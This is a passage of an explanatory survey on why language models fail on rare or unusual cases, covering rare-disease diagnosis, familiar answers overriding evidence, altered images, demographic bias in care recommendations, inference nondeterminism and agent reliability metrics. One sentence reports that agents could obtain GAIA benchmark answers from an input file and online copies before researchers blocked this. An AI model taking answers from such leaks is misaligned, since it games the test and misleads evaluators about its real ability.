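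Interference also followed the predicted pattern. The researchers measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that the comparison task needed, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The value was about 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely from batch to batch. It averaged less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

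Larger models did better on rare cases in these experiments, which is good evidence against the claim that language models fail on such cases because they have too many parameters. Interference may also explain why the model trained on invented profiles, described in an earlier section, did badly on rarely mentioned people despite having ample capacity. However, the evidence doesn't cover the rarest cases. Even at one item in ten batches, a full OLMo run would contain about 5,000 examples of the task, whereas a medical fact may appear once or twice. The tasks were also artificial, and nobody has repeated the experiment on models of the size people now use.

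Making a model larger does not help it learn a task that never appears in its training data. Such a task has a frequency and utility of zero, so it produces no updates for the model to retain. A larger model may still handle a new case that follows a rule it has learned, as the OLMo models did with unseen pairs of words. For example, it might predict what happens when two well-documented aircraft faults occur together, but it has no information about a defect that nobody has described.

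### Why accuracy on rare groups can require memorisation

In 2020, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner may have to memorise single examples to be accurate on rare groups. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, in which 2,000 diseases appear exactly once and 500 appear exactly twice. When there are this many small groups, most single cases come from real diseases, and some future patients will have those diseases. A learner that ignores single cases because any one of them could be a recording error could therefore be less accurate for those patients.

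Turing's method, which an earlier section used for unseen species of butterfly, also estimates how many. The share of new patients whose disease appeared exactly once in the records is about twice the number of diseases that appeared twice, divided by the number of records:

$$\frac{2 \times 500}{10{,}000} = 10\%$$

A learner that ignored the single cases could get all of these patients wrong and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Another 20% or so of new patients (2,000 divided by 10,000) would have diseases that appear nowhere in the records, and memorising the records would not help with them.

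Whether Feldman's argument holds depends on the data. If most single cases were errors, memorising them would do harm. If a rare disease resembled a common one closely enough, the learner could diagnose it from the general pattern without memorising individual cases. Huang and colleagues consider their results consistent with the argument, because the larger models retained scattered examples long enough to learn the rule behind them.

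This puts accuracy in conflict with privacy. The only record of a rare disease is the one the model most needs to retain, and it may also be the easiest to trace to a person. Brown and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for some learning problems, an accurate learner has to memorise even irrelevant information about its examples. A model may therefore be unable to keep the link between symptoms and diagnosis without also keeping the patient's other details.

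### Accuracy on rare facts

Recent measurements confirm that models are less accurate on facts that appear less often in their training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small open model, on questions sorted by how many training documents contained the answer. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. Even when each question came with a relevant text, the model did better on answers that had been frequent in training.

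The largest models have stored more rare facts than their answers suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to just before the answer, and whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions in different forms. They used an article's page views as a rough measure of how common its facts are.

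Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without step-by-step reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised recall by 11 points for popular facts and 20 points for rare ones, but seldom helped with facts that a model had not stored. Model size mainly affected storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from the model fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common.

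A large model may therefore still have stored a rare fact that it gets wrong when asked. But the storage test used subjects with their own Wikipedia pages, which are already fairly well known. It also gave the model about a hundred words of the original article, whereas a doctor asking about an unusual patient has no such passage to supply.

Even a fact that a model can recall may not reach the user. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that common sampling methods discard improbable tokens before choosing one. Suppose a model gives "50 mg" a probability of 0.92 and the correct "5 mg" a probability of 0.08. If the software keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total of 90%, it removes "5 mg", and a doctor could ask a hundred times without seeing the correct dose.

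### Rare diseases

The gap can be large in medicine. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of findings, such as seizures or short stature, from 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct.

| System | Disease affects at least 1 in 100,000 people | Disease is rarer than that |
|---|---|---|
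| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B, tuned for medicine | 36.5% | 3.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, tuned for medicine | 40.5% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion parameters | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Search of disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The two OpenBioLLM models give the cleanest comparison of size, because their makers tuned both with the same recipe. The larger one was about a tenth more accurate on the less rare diseases and nearly twice as accurate on the rarest. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were almost level on the less rare diseases, but DeepSeek was more than three times as accurate on the rarest. The utility ranking predicts this pattern, since a bigger model's extra capacity goes to what a smaller one had to leave out. DeepSeek's model is also newer than Llama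 and had different training data, so size may not explain the whole difference between those two.

Comparing all the returned answers overstates the benefit of reasoning. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered for only 849 of the 939 patients with the rarest diseases, and the missing cases were harder than average. On the patients for whom it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 points.

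The last row is a simple program that compares a patient's findings with a stored profile of each of 8,553 diseases. Rare diseases have profiles just as common ones do, so the program's accuracy falls much less. The 25.6% figure may be too high because the profiles and the patient records share sources. A stricter check lowered it to 5.2%.

A disease's prevalence is only a rough guide to how often texts mention it. Jiang and colleagues also compared diseases that texts mention about equally often, and the gap between rarer and less rare ones remained, but they had too few matching pairs to rule out text frequency as the cause. Some of the gap may arise because the rarest diseases are harder to recognise.

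Other evidence also indicates that the problem is serious outside curated case reports. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) drew its cases directly from clinical notes, and four medical students checked the diagnoses. According to Badhe and colleagues, open models in that study missed about 60% of the rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant symptoms.

### Training on text that models wrote

Rare cases may become rarer if developers train new models on the output of old ones. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeated training of this kind loses rare patterns, a finding that *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites among the risks of rare data. Chance alone can cause the loss. If a disease appears in one in a thousand generated case reports, a new training set of a thousand such reports has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. The next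 model then has no examples of the disease to learn from and will not mention it either.

Sampling settings can speed this up. Suppose a model gives a common disease a probability of 99% and a rare one 1%. At a temperature of 0.5, the rare disease appears in only about 0.01% of the output. In the earlier example, that change moved a rare feature from tenth place to hundredth.

Generated text can also help a model learn rare cases if developers choose what to generate. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes RaDaR, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 artificial ones built around the symptoms of rare diseases. Within the range tested, its results improved as more artificial cases were added. It also outperformed DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on public benchmarks and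 on patients from four outside centres. In a randomised trial, doctors who used RaDaR were 21 percentage points more accurate on rare diseases than doctors who had only internet search. Developers can therefore improve a model's performance on rare cases without making it larger, provided they know which cases are missing and have reliable descriptions from which to generate more.

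## When the familiar answer overrides the facts of the case

In the earlier dosing example, a model that has stored the rare-disease dose of 5 mg may still answer "50 mg", because that is the familiar answer. Psychologists call the human form of this mistake the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps a person from seeing that the case needs a different one.

A simplified calculation shows how association and evidence compete. Suppose the drug's name alone makes "50 mg" 20 times as probable as "5 mg", and the mention of the rare disease shifts the odds towards "5 mg" by a factor of 10. The odds are then:

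$$\frac{P(\text{50 mg})}{P(\text{5 mg})} = 20 \times \frac{1}{10} = 2$$

The evidence changed the probabilities, but the model still rates "50 mg" twice as likely as "5 mg". If the evidence shifted the odds by a factor of 100, the model would rate "5 mg" five times as likely as "50 mg". Relying on what is common can be reasonable, and doctors do it too, because few coughs are signs of a rare disease. It becomes a mistake when the evidence settles the question and the model gives it too little weight.

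### The pull of an old meaning

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this competition by giving familiar words temporary meanings. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and the model has to give a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The correct answer is "forest", and the tempting one is "hospital". In the control prompt, the glossary gives the meaning "forest" to a neutral word such as "class", which has no strong link to hospitals. The interference is the advantage that "forest" loses when the redefined word is "doctor":

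$$S = \ln P(\text{forest}) - \ln P(\text{hospital}), \qquad \text{interference} = S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{conflict}}$$

For a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, $S$ averaged 16.64 with neutral words and 8.03 with "doctor", an interference of 8.61. "Forest" was still more likely than "hospital", but the odds in its favour fell from about 17 million to one to about 3,000 to one. A test that only marked answers right or wrong would have missed the effect.

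Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four framings, on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Every model showed interference on average. Wang also measured the old association separately by asking for a word related to "doctor" without a glossary. The more strongly a model preferred "hospital" there, the more interference it showed under the redefinition. After allowing for differences such as word frequency and model size, each extra unit of preference, on the same logarithmic scale as $S$, came with about 0.11 units of interference, so only a small part of the old association's strength carried over.

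The prediction failed for opposites, such as "small" redefined as "big", possibly because those prompts asked for a synonym instead of a related word. Larger models and those tuned to follow instructions showed less interference, so today's much larger models may do better. Wang also measured probabilities for two fixed answers instead of letting the models write freely.

A further experiment, on opposites in five of the smaller models, suggests that a remedy may need to strengthen the link to the new meaning as well as weaken the link to the old one. Wang copied internal values from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one at the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question. This restored almost all of the correct answer's lost advantage. Values copied from a different redefinition also lowered the familiar answer's score, but they lowered the correct answer's score much more.

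### Medical questions with the right answer removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on familiar patterns when answering medical exam questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question, and they kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. They then asked six models to answer the questions, reasoning step by step.

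| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy on altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. However, the task is slightly different, because a model can answer an ordinary question by picking the best option without being sure it is right, but on an altered question it has to reject every treatment or diagnosis on the list. Examination questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, and the second-best step may look acceptable once the best is missing.

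People may also find "none of the above" awkward. Bedi and colleagues did not test any doctors, but a 2025 paper by Tam and colleagues, cited in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), describes similar patterns in how people and models handle that option. The test also cannot show a model choosing the familiar answer, because that answer is removed from the list. The lower scores are good evidence that examination results overstate reliability, but weak evidence about why the scores fall.

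A larger test suggests that the wording of the replacement option strongly affects how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers from three sets of medical questions and tested 17 models. On difficult real cases with three wrong options left, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. With the same cases and wrong options, it chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time.

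These phrases differ in meaning, and "I don't know" is arguably not the right reply from a model that has ruled out every option. But in each version, when GPT-5.2 did not choose the phrase, it chose a wrong answer, which would be worse for a patient than any of the three replies. Ordinary questions would not reveal this problem. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* reports that even the earlier GPT-5 scored 95.6% on MedQA.

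### Questions designed as traps

A question can keep the usual format but include a detail that rules out the usual answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 such questions. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes bleeding more likely and often appears in texts about brain haemorrhage. But this patient has no brain, so a brain haemorrhage is impossible. Just over half the questions also offer the option of seeking more information.

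Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, mostly from 2024, scored lower: DeepSeek-R1 got 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 50%, and OpenAI's o1 got 48%. When asked about a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 suggested measuring at the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. The models were also overconfident, with confidence measured by how consistently they repeated an answer over 15 runs.

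Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since a panel of physicians judged that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer the questions. But the comparison group was small, with five physicians, and the questions were deliberately strange. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases and that the study's reviewers did not confirm that the questions specifically measure the Einstellung effect.

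Newer models have closed the gap on this test. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara and colleagues, January 2026) reported that strong reasoning models performed on a par with physicians. On the questions that physicians most often missed, the best five models gave correct answers with high confidence 55% to 70% of the time. The 2025 scores are therefore not a limit on what language models can do. However, the questions are public, so newer models may have trained on them, which could account for some of the gain.

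Paired cases give stronger evidence about the mechanism. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. The first case in a pair is typical of one disease. The other keeps most of the description but changes the decisive symptoms, so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them. The main measure counts only pairs in which the model got the typical case right:

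$$\text{bias trap rate} = \frac{\text{altered cases given the old diagnosis}}{\text{typical cases diagnosed correctly}}$$

If a model diagnoses 80 typical cases correctly and repeats the original diagnosis in 20 of the altered versions, its rate of this error is 25%. Neither ignorance of the original disease nor the answer format, which is the same for both cases, can explain such errors.

Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems and found that leading models were accurate on typical cases but often gave the familiar diagnosis when decisive symptoms pointed to a different one. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 overlooked those symptoms. In the others, it mentioned them but either analysed them too little or explained them away. Written reasoning can therefore include the right evidence and still end in the familiar, wrong diagnosis.

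### Altered images of familiar things

Images allow a simpler test, because anyone can count the legs on an animal. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The pictures included a three-legged bird and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. When an animal had an extra leg, accuracy was 2%.

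The models had usually received the information they needed. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing components, and it distinguished the leg counts with 95% accuracy. Some of the other pictures were hard even for people, who scored from about 45% to 96% under a time limit.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, uses easier pictures, mostly with small numbers to count. It has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones, though these figures somewhat overstate how well one person would do, because each answer was the majority vote of 25 people. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their errors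 on the altered images they gave the usual number.

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, got 64.6% of the altered images right. High accuracy on ordinary images appears to be weak evidence that a model is using the picture, since it could answer most of those questions from memory.

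Models wrongly gave the usual number for 64–67% of images with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of images with a part added. If the same pattern holds for real inspections, a model would be more likely to overlook a missing bolt than an extra one.

Models can make a similar error with medical images. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models on brain scans in which they had replaced the tumour's brightness pattern with one from a different type of scan. Across these and four other kinds of picture, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts first stated the usual expectation, which probably made the test harder. For the scans, the models had to spot an inconsistency, not diagnose a patient.

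### The same mechanism applied to people

Text associates groups of people with particular illnesses, habits and treatments. When a record mentions that a patient is homeless, for example, these associations may compete with the symptoms. Researchers measure the effect by changing only the stated group and leaving the rest of the case alone. For a group $g$ and a recommendation $r$, such as admission to hospital, the average effect over $n$ cases is:

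$$D_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(r \mid \text{case}_i, g) - P(r \mid \text{case}_i, \text{no group stated})\Big]$$

If a model recommends admission for 30% of cases when no group is stated and for 38% of the same cases when the patient is labelled "homeless", the effect $D_g$ is 8 percentage points. Each version of a case needs several runs because answers also vary by chance. $D_g$ is an average, so it can hide harm. If the label raises the admission rate by 10 points in half of the cases and lowers it by 10 points in the rest, $D_g$ is zero.

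An employer can also use this method for job applicants, by submitting the same CV with different names or stated groups and comparing the scores. Names make the result harder to interpret, because a name may also suggest age or social class.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is a large medical study of this kind. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details. They collected more than 1.7 million answers, about six from each model for each version.

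All nine models treated some groups differently. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy* reports that they recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes than for patients with low or middle incomes. Recommending more care can harm patients, because an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes them to risk without benefit.

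### Which differences medicine justifies

It is sometimes correct to treat groups of patients differently. A woman of childbearing age with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, and a man does not. Sickle cell disease is much more common in people with ancestors from some parts of the world than in others. Staff may have good reason to admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. A group label is medically relevant if it changes the probability of a disease, the risks of a treatment or the practical chances of recovery, given everything else in the record.

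Even a real difference in risk may not justify a different decision. Suppose an assessment is worthwhile only when the chance of a disorder is above 20%, and the chance is 8% in one group and 12% in another. Neither group should get the assessment routinely. A model that recommended it for most members of the second group would treat a modest statistical difference as if it were a symptom.

Income is not a clinical reason to scan one patient with a head injury and not another. *AI health literacy* reports that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found. Some associations are false. *Same child, different risk* cites work by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated discredited claims about racial differences.

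The direction of the bias varies between models and tasks, so a hospital cannot rely on one published result for every model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three popular Chinese models. Qwen suggested lower needs for pain medication in women and higher transfer rates for uninsured patients. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to underrepresent ethnic minorities when it wrote teaching cases. Differences by education were less common than those by sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

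More recent work covers single specialties. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to simulated clinic patients. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) varied both the clinical detail and the patient's description in 100 invented emergency cases. Varying both helps test whether a label competes with symptoms, because its effect should then shrink as the record gives stronger evidence about the symptoms.

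### What reasoning and debiasing have achieved

Explicit reasoning has helped more in medicine than in counting. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost 26 to 38. All six received the same instruction to reason step by step, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference. Guo and colleagues found that such an instruction raised the average rate of choosing "None of the above" by only 2 to 9 points, depending on the question set. It also made GPT-5.2 about 10 to 13 points less accurate when the correct answer was available.

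On altered images, Alzahrani and colleagues tried several remedies, starting from an average accuracy of 49.5%:

| Remedy | Models tested | Average gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some images have unrealistic counts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Increase the model's internal attention to those parts | 14 | 3.3 points |
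| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |

These gains are small compared with the 42-point drop between ordinary and altered images. Reasoning was off in the main test, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were not among the four models tested with it on, so those two might do better in normal use. Vo and colleagues got a larger gain of 21 points by removing the background. They also found that, on some questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. In the test by Sun and colleagues, cropped and enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open models or made them worse.

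Asking a model for several answers can produce one that uses evidence a single answer would miss. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that the chance of at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points with eight attempts instead of one. Some of that increase would come from luck, and the user still has to work out which of the eight answers is right.

Learned associations are usually right, so weakening all of them also does harm. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) warns that this can correct errors on unusual images but introduce new ones on ordinary images. Training on both kinds of case looks more promising. Models trained on board games with only the normal or only the reversed winning rule got worse at the opposite rule, while training on both rules improved performance more broadly.

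Deleting group labels from medical records has the same drawback. It would prevent some unjustified differences in recommendations, but a model may recommend a harmful drug if the record doesn't show that the patient could be pregnant. Other details, such as an address, may reveal the group anyway. A hospital could instead run each case with and without the label and have a clinician review any recommendation that changes. Simple instructions to avoid bias are easier to add but can leave some social and economic differences in place.

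### Telling an association from other causes

An error that looks like the result of a memorised association may instead occur because the model doesn't know the relevant fact, misreads the image or misunderstands the answer format. The counting tests rule out most of these causes. The models usually answer the ordinary version correctly, and their errors on the altered version cluster on the familiar number, whereas simple miscounting would scatter them. Wang's experiment also points to memorisation, because a neutral word reduces the interference and a stronger old association usually increases it.

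The studies of patients' groups establish less about the cause. Only the label changes, so it must cause any consistent difference in the answers, but the model could have learned that response in several ways. Pretraining text may link the group with a treatment. Post-training may have taught the model to be especially cautious with vulnerable patients, which could also lead it to recommend more urgent care. A model tuned on hospital records may reproduce doctors' unequal decisions. Bias can also arise without any associations in text. *AI health literacy* describes an earlier hospital algorithm that was biased because its designers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need.

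Open models with public training data could help separate these causes. Researchers could count how often each group appears near each treatment in the text and check whether the counts predict the size of the bias. They could also compare the same model before and after post-training. The most direct test would be to remove the suspected association from one of two identical copies of a training text, train a small model on each copy, and give both models the same patient cases.

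## Unstable answers: repetition, rewording and faulty tools

A model that falls back on a familiar answer tends to make the same mistake every time, but other mistakes appear only some of the time. A doctor who asks twice for the rare-disease dose may see "5 mg" in the morning and "50 mg" in the afternoon. The change could come from random sampling, rounding in the server's arithmetic, or a small difference in how the doctor typed the question. Engineers can switch off the sampling and control the rounding, but neither step makes a model less sensitive to wording.

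### Why identical questions get different answers

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which removes the randomness of sampling. A trained model is a fixed set of parameters and a fixed series of arithmetic operations. If the hardware carries out those operations in the same order and with the same rounding, greedy decoding gives the same output for the same input every time. Users who still see different answers often wrongly conclude that neural networks are inherently non-deterministic.

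Commercial servers do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order can change the result because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

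A server handles questions from many users in one batch, and the batch size affects how the chips divide up their sums. Other users' questions can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities the model calculates when answering a doctor's question. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this in 2025 as a primary reason most language model services appear non-deterministic.

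The last digits matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Rounding would seldom reverse probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, but it could easily reverse 0.5001 and 0.4999. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS*, greedy decoding picks "eggs" when numbers are added in one order and "butter" when they are added in another, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that near-ties are common in reasoning models, whose long answers also give them many chances to diverge.

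The same paper ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied across these combinations with 16-bit numbers, while 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory, brought the variation close to zero. A less demanding correction in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) narrows the differences between number formats and adds less than 4% to the running time for small batches, but it does not guarantee identical outputs. Outputs do match bit for bit when the software keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size.

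A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines could use such software to let its auditors replay a disputed answer exactly. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. If a model gives "50 mg" a probability of 0.52, every doctor who asks will get 50 mg under greedy decoding, and none of them will see the disagreement between runs that might have made somebody check.

### Measuring reliability

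Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how steadily agents behave. They are based at Princeton University and borrowed their four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people:

| Dimension | What its metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
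| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, changes of data format, and rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination, meaning higher confidence on successes than on failures; and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they took from GAIA require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

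The agents attempted each task five times. The temperature was zero wherever the developer allowed users to set it, which excludes reasoning models. For outcome consistency, let $p_1$ be the share of successful runs on the first task, $p_2$ the share on the second, and so on up to the last of the $T$ tasks:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \cdots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

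A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The measure separates agents that look the same on average:

| | Always fails the same 30% of tasks | Fails at random 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 70% | 17% |

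An employer could learn which tasks the consistent agent fails and give those to a person. The random agent could fail any task, so the employer would have to check all its work. Five runs are too few to show how erratic the random agent is. All five outcomes would match by chance on about 17% of its tasks, and its expected score would be 0.33 instead of 0.16.

An agent can score high on consistency while getting most tasks wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of the tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the three agents with the highest overall reliability. Its score was high because it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

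### What the study found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the final scores. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Outcome consistency was between 0.55 and 0.87, robustness to rewording between 0.76 and 0.96, and calibration between 0.36 and 0.93.

These figures replace those in the first version of the study, which gave outcome consistency as 30% to 75%. A mistake in the original formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, so the old figures were in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an input file and from copies online, and blocked both routes.

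Newer models were much more accurate but only somewhat more reliable, as Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 show:

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
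| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced, but GPT-5.5 did better on τ-bench. Calibration rose from 0.73 to 0.89 and the rewording score from 0.87 to 1.00, according to Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. That is a very small change with 26 tasks, because a single task going from a three-two split to five matching outcomes would add 0.037.

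Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which makes their work harder to audit.

None of these scores covers models released since May 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Toloka, a company that sells training and test data, got similar results when it ran 18 models on unpublished office tasks. In its *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in all five attempts on 52% of tasks. An agent could get this result by always solving the same 52% of tasks, or by having an 88% chance of success on every task, since 0.88 to the fifth power is about 0.53.

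### Rewording and tool failures

To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The score is the accuracy on rewritten tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 on GAIA because casual phrasing cut its accuracy from 79% to about 70%.

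The losses were generally smaller on τ-bench. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, the same misreading may lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the wrong page. Some rewrites may also have changed the meaning, since the filtering the paper describes only stripped formatting and discarded very short versions.

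Most agents scored close to 1 for tool failures, such as timeouts and server errors, but this test was gentler than its settings suggest. The researchers set a 20% chance of a fault in each call to a tool. In their pseudocode, the program that creates the fault then retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that reach the agent as failures is therefore:

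$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

An agent that made ten calls per task would meet at least one failure in about 19% of its tasks. High scores on this test show that agents cope with occasional faults, but they are weak evidence of how agents would perform on a day when a hospital's database is down half the time.

Format changes, such as writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" or renaming a data field, also did little harm to most agents' performance. Rabanser and colleagues note that real systems change in more ways than they tested.

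### How far to trust the overall score

Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. This is sensible, but an agent with a high reliability score is not necessarily safe. The safety scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement of each transcript.

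The average combines measures that behave differently. Robustness was already above 0.9 for most agents, so that third of the average had little room to rise. Predictability is the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be 100% sure would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 79.2% on GAIA and a predictability score of 0.80. Its discrimination was 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so its stated confidence was almost no help in identifying its failures.

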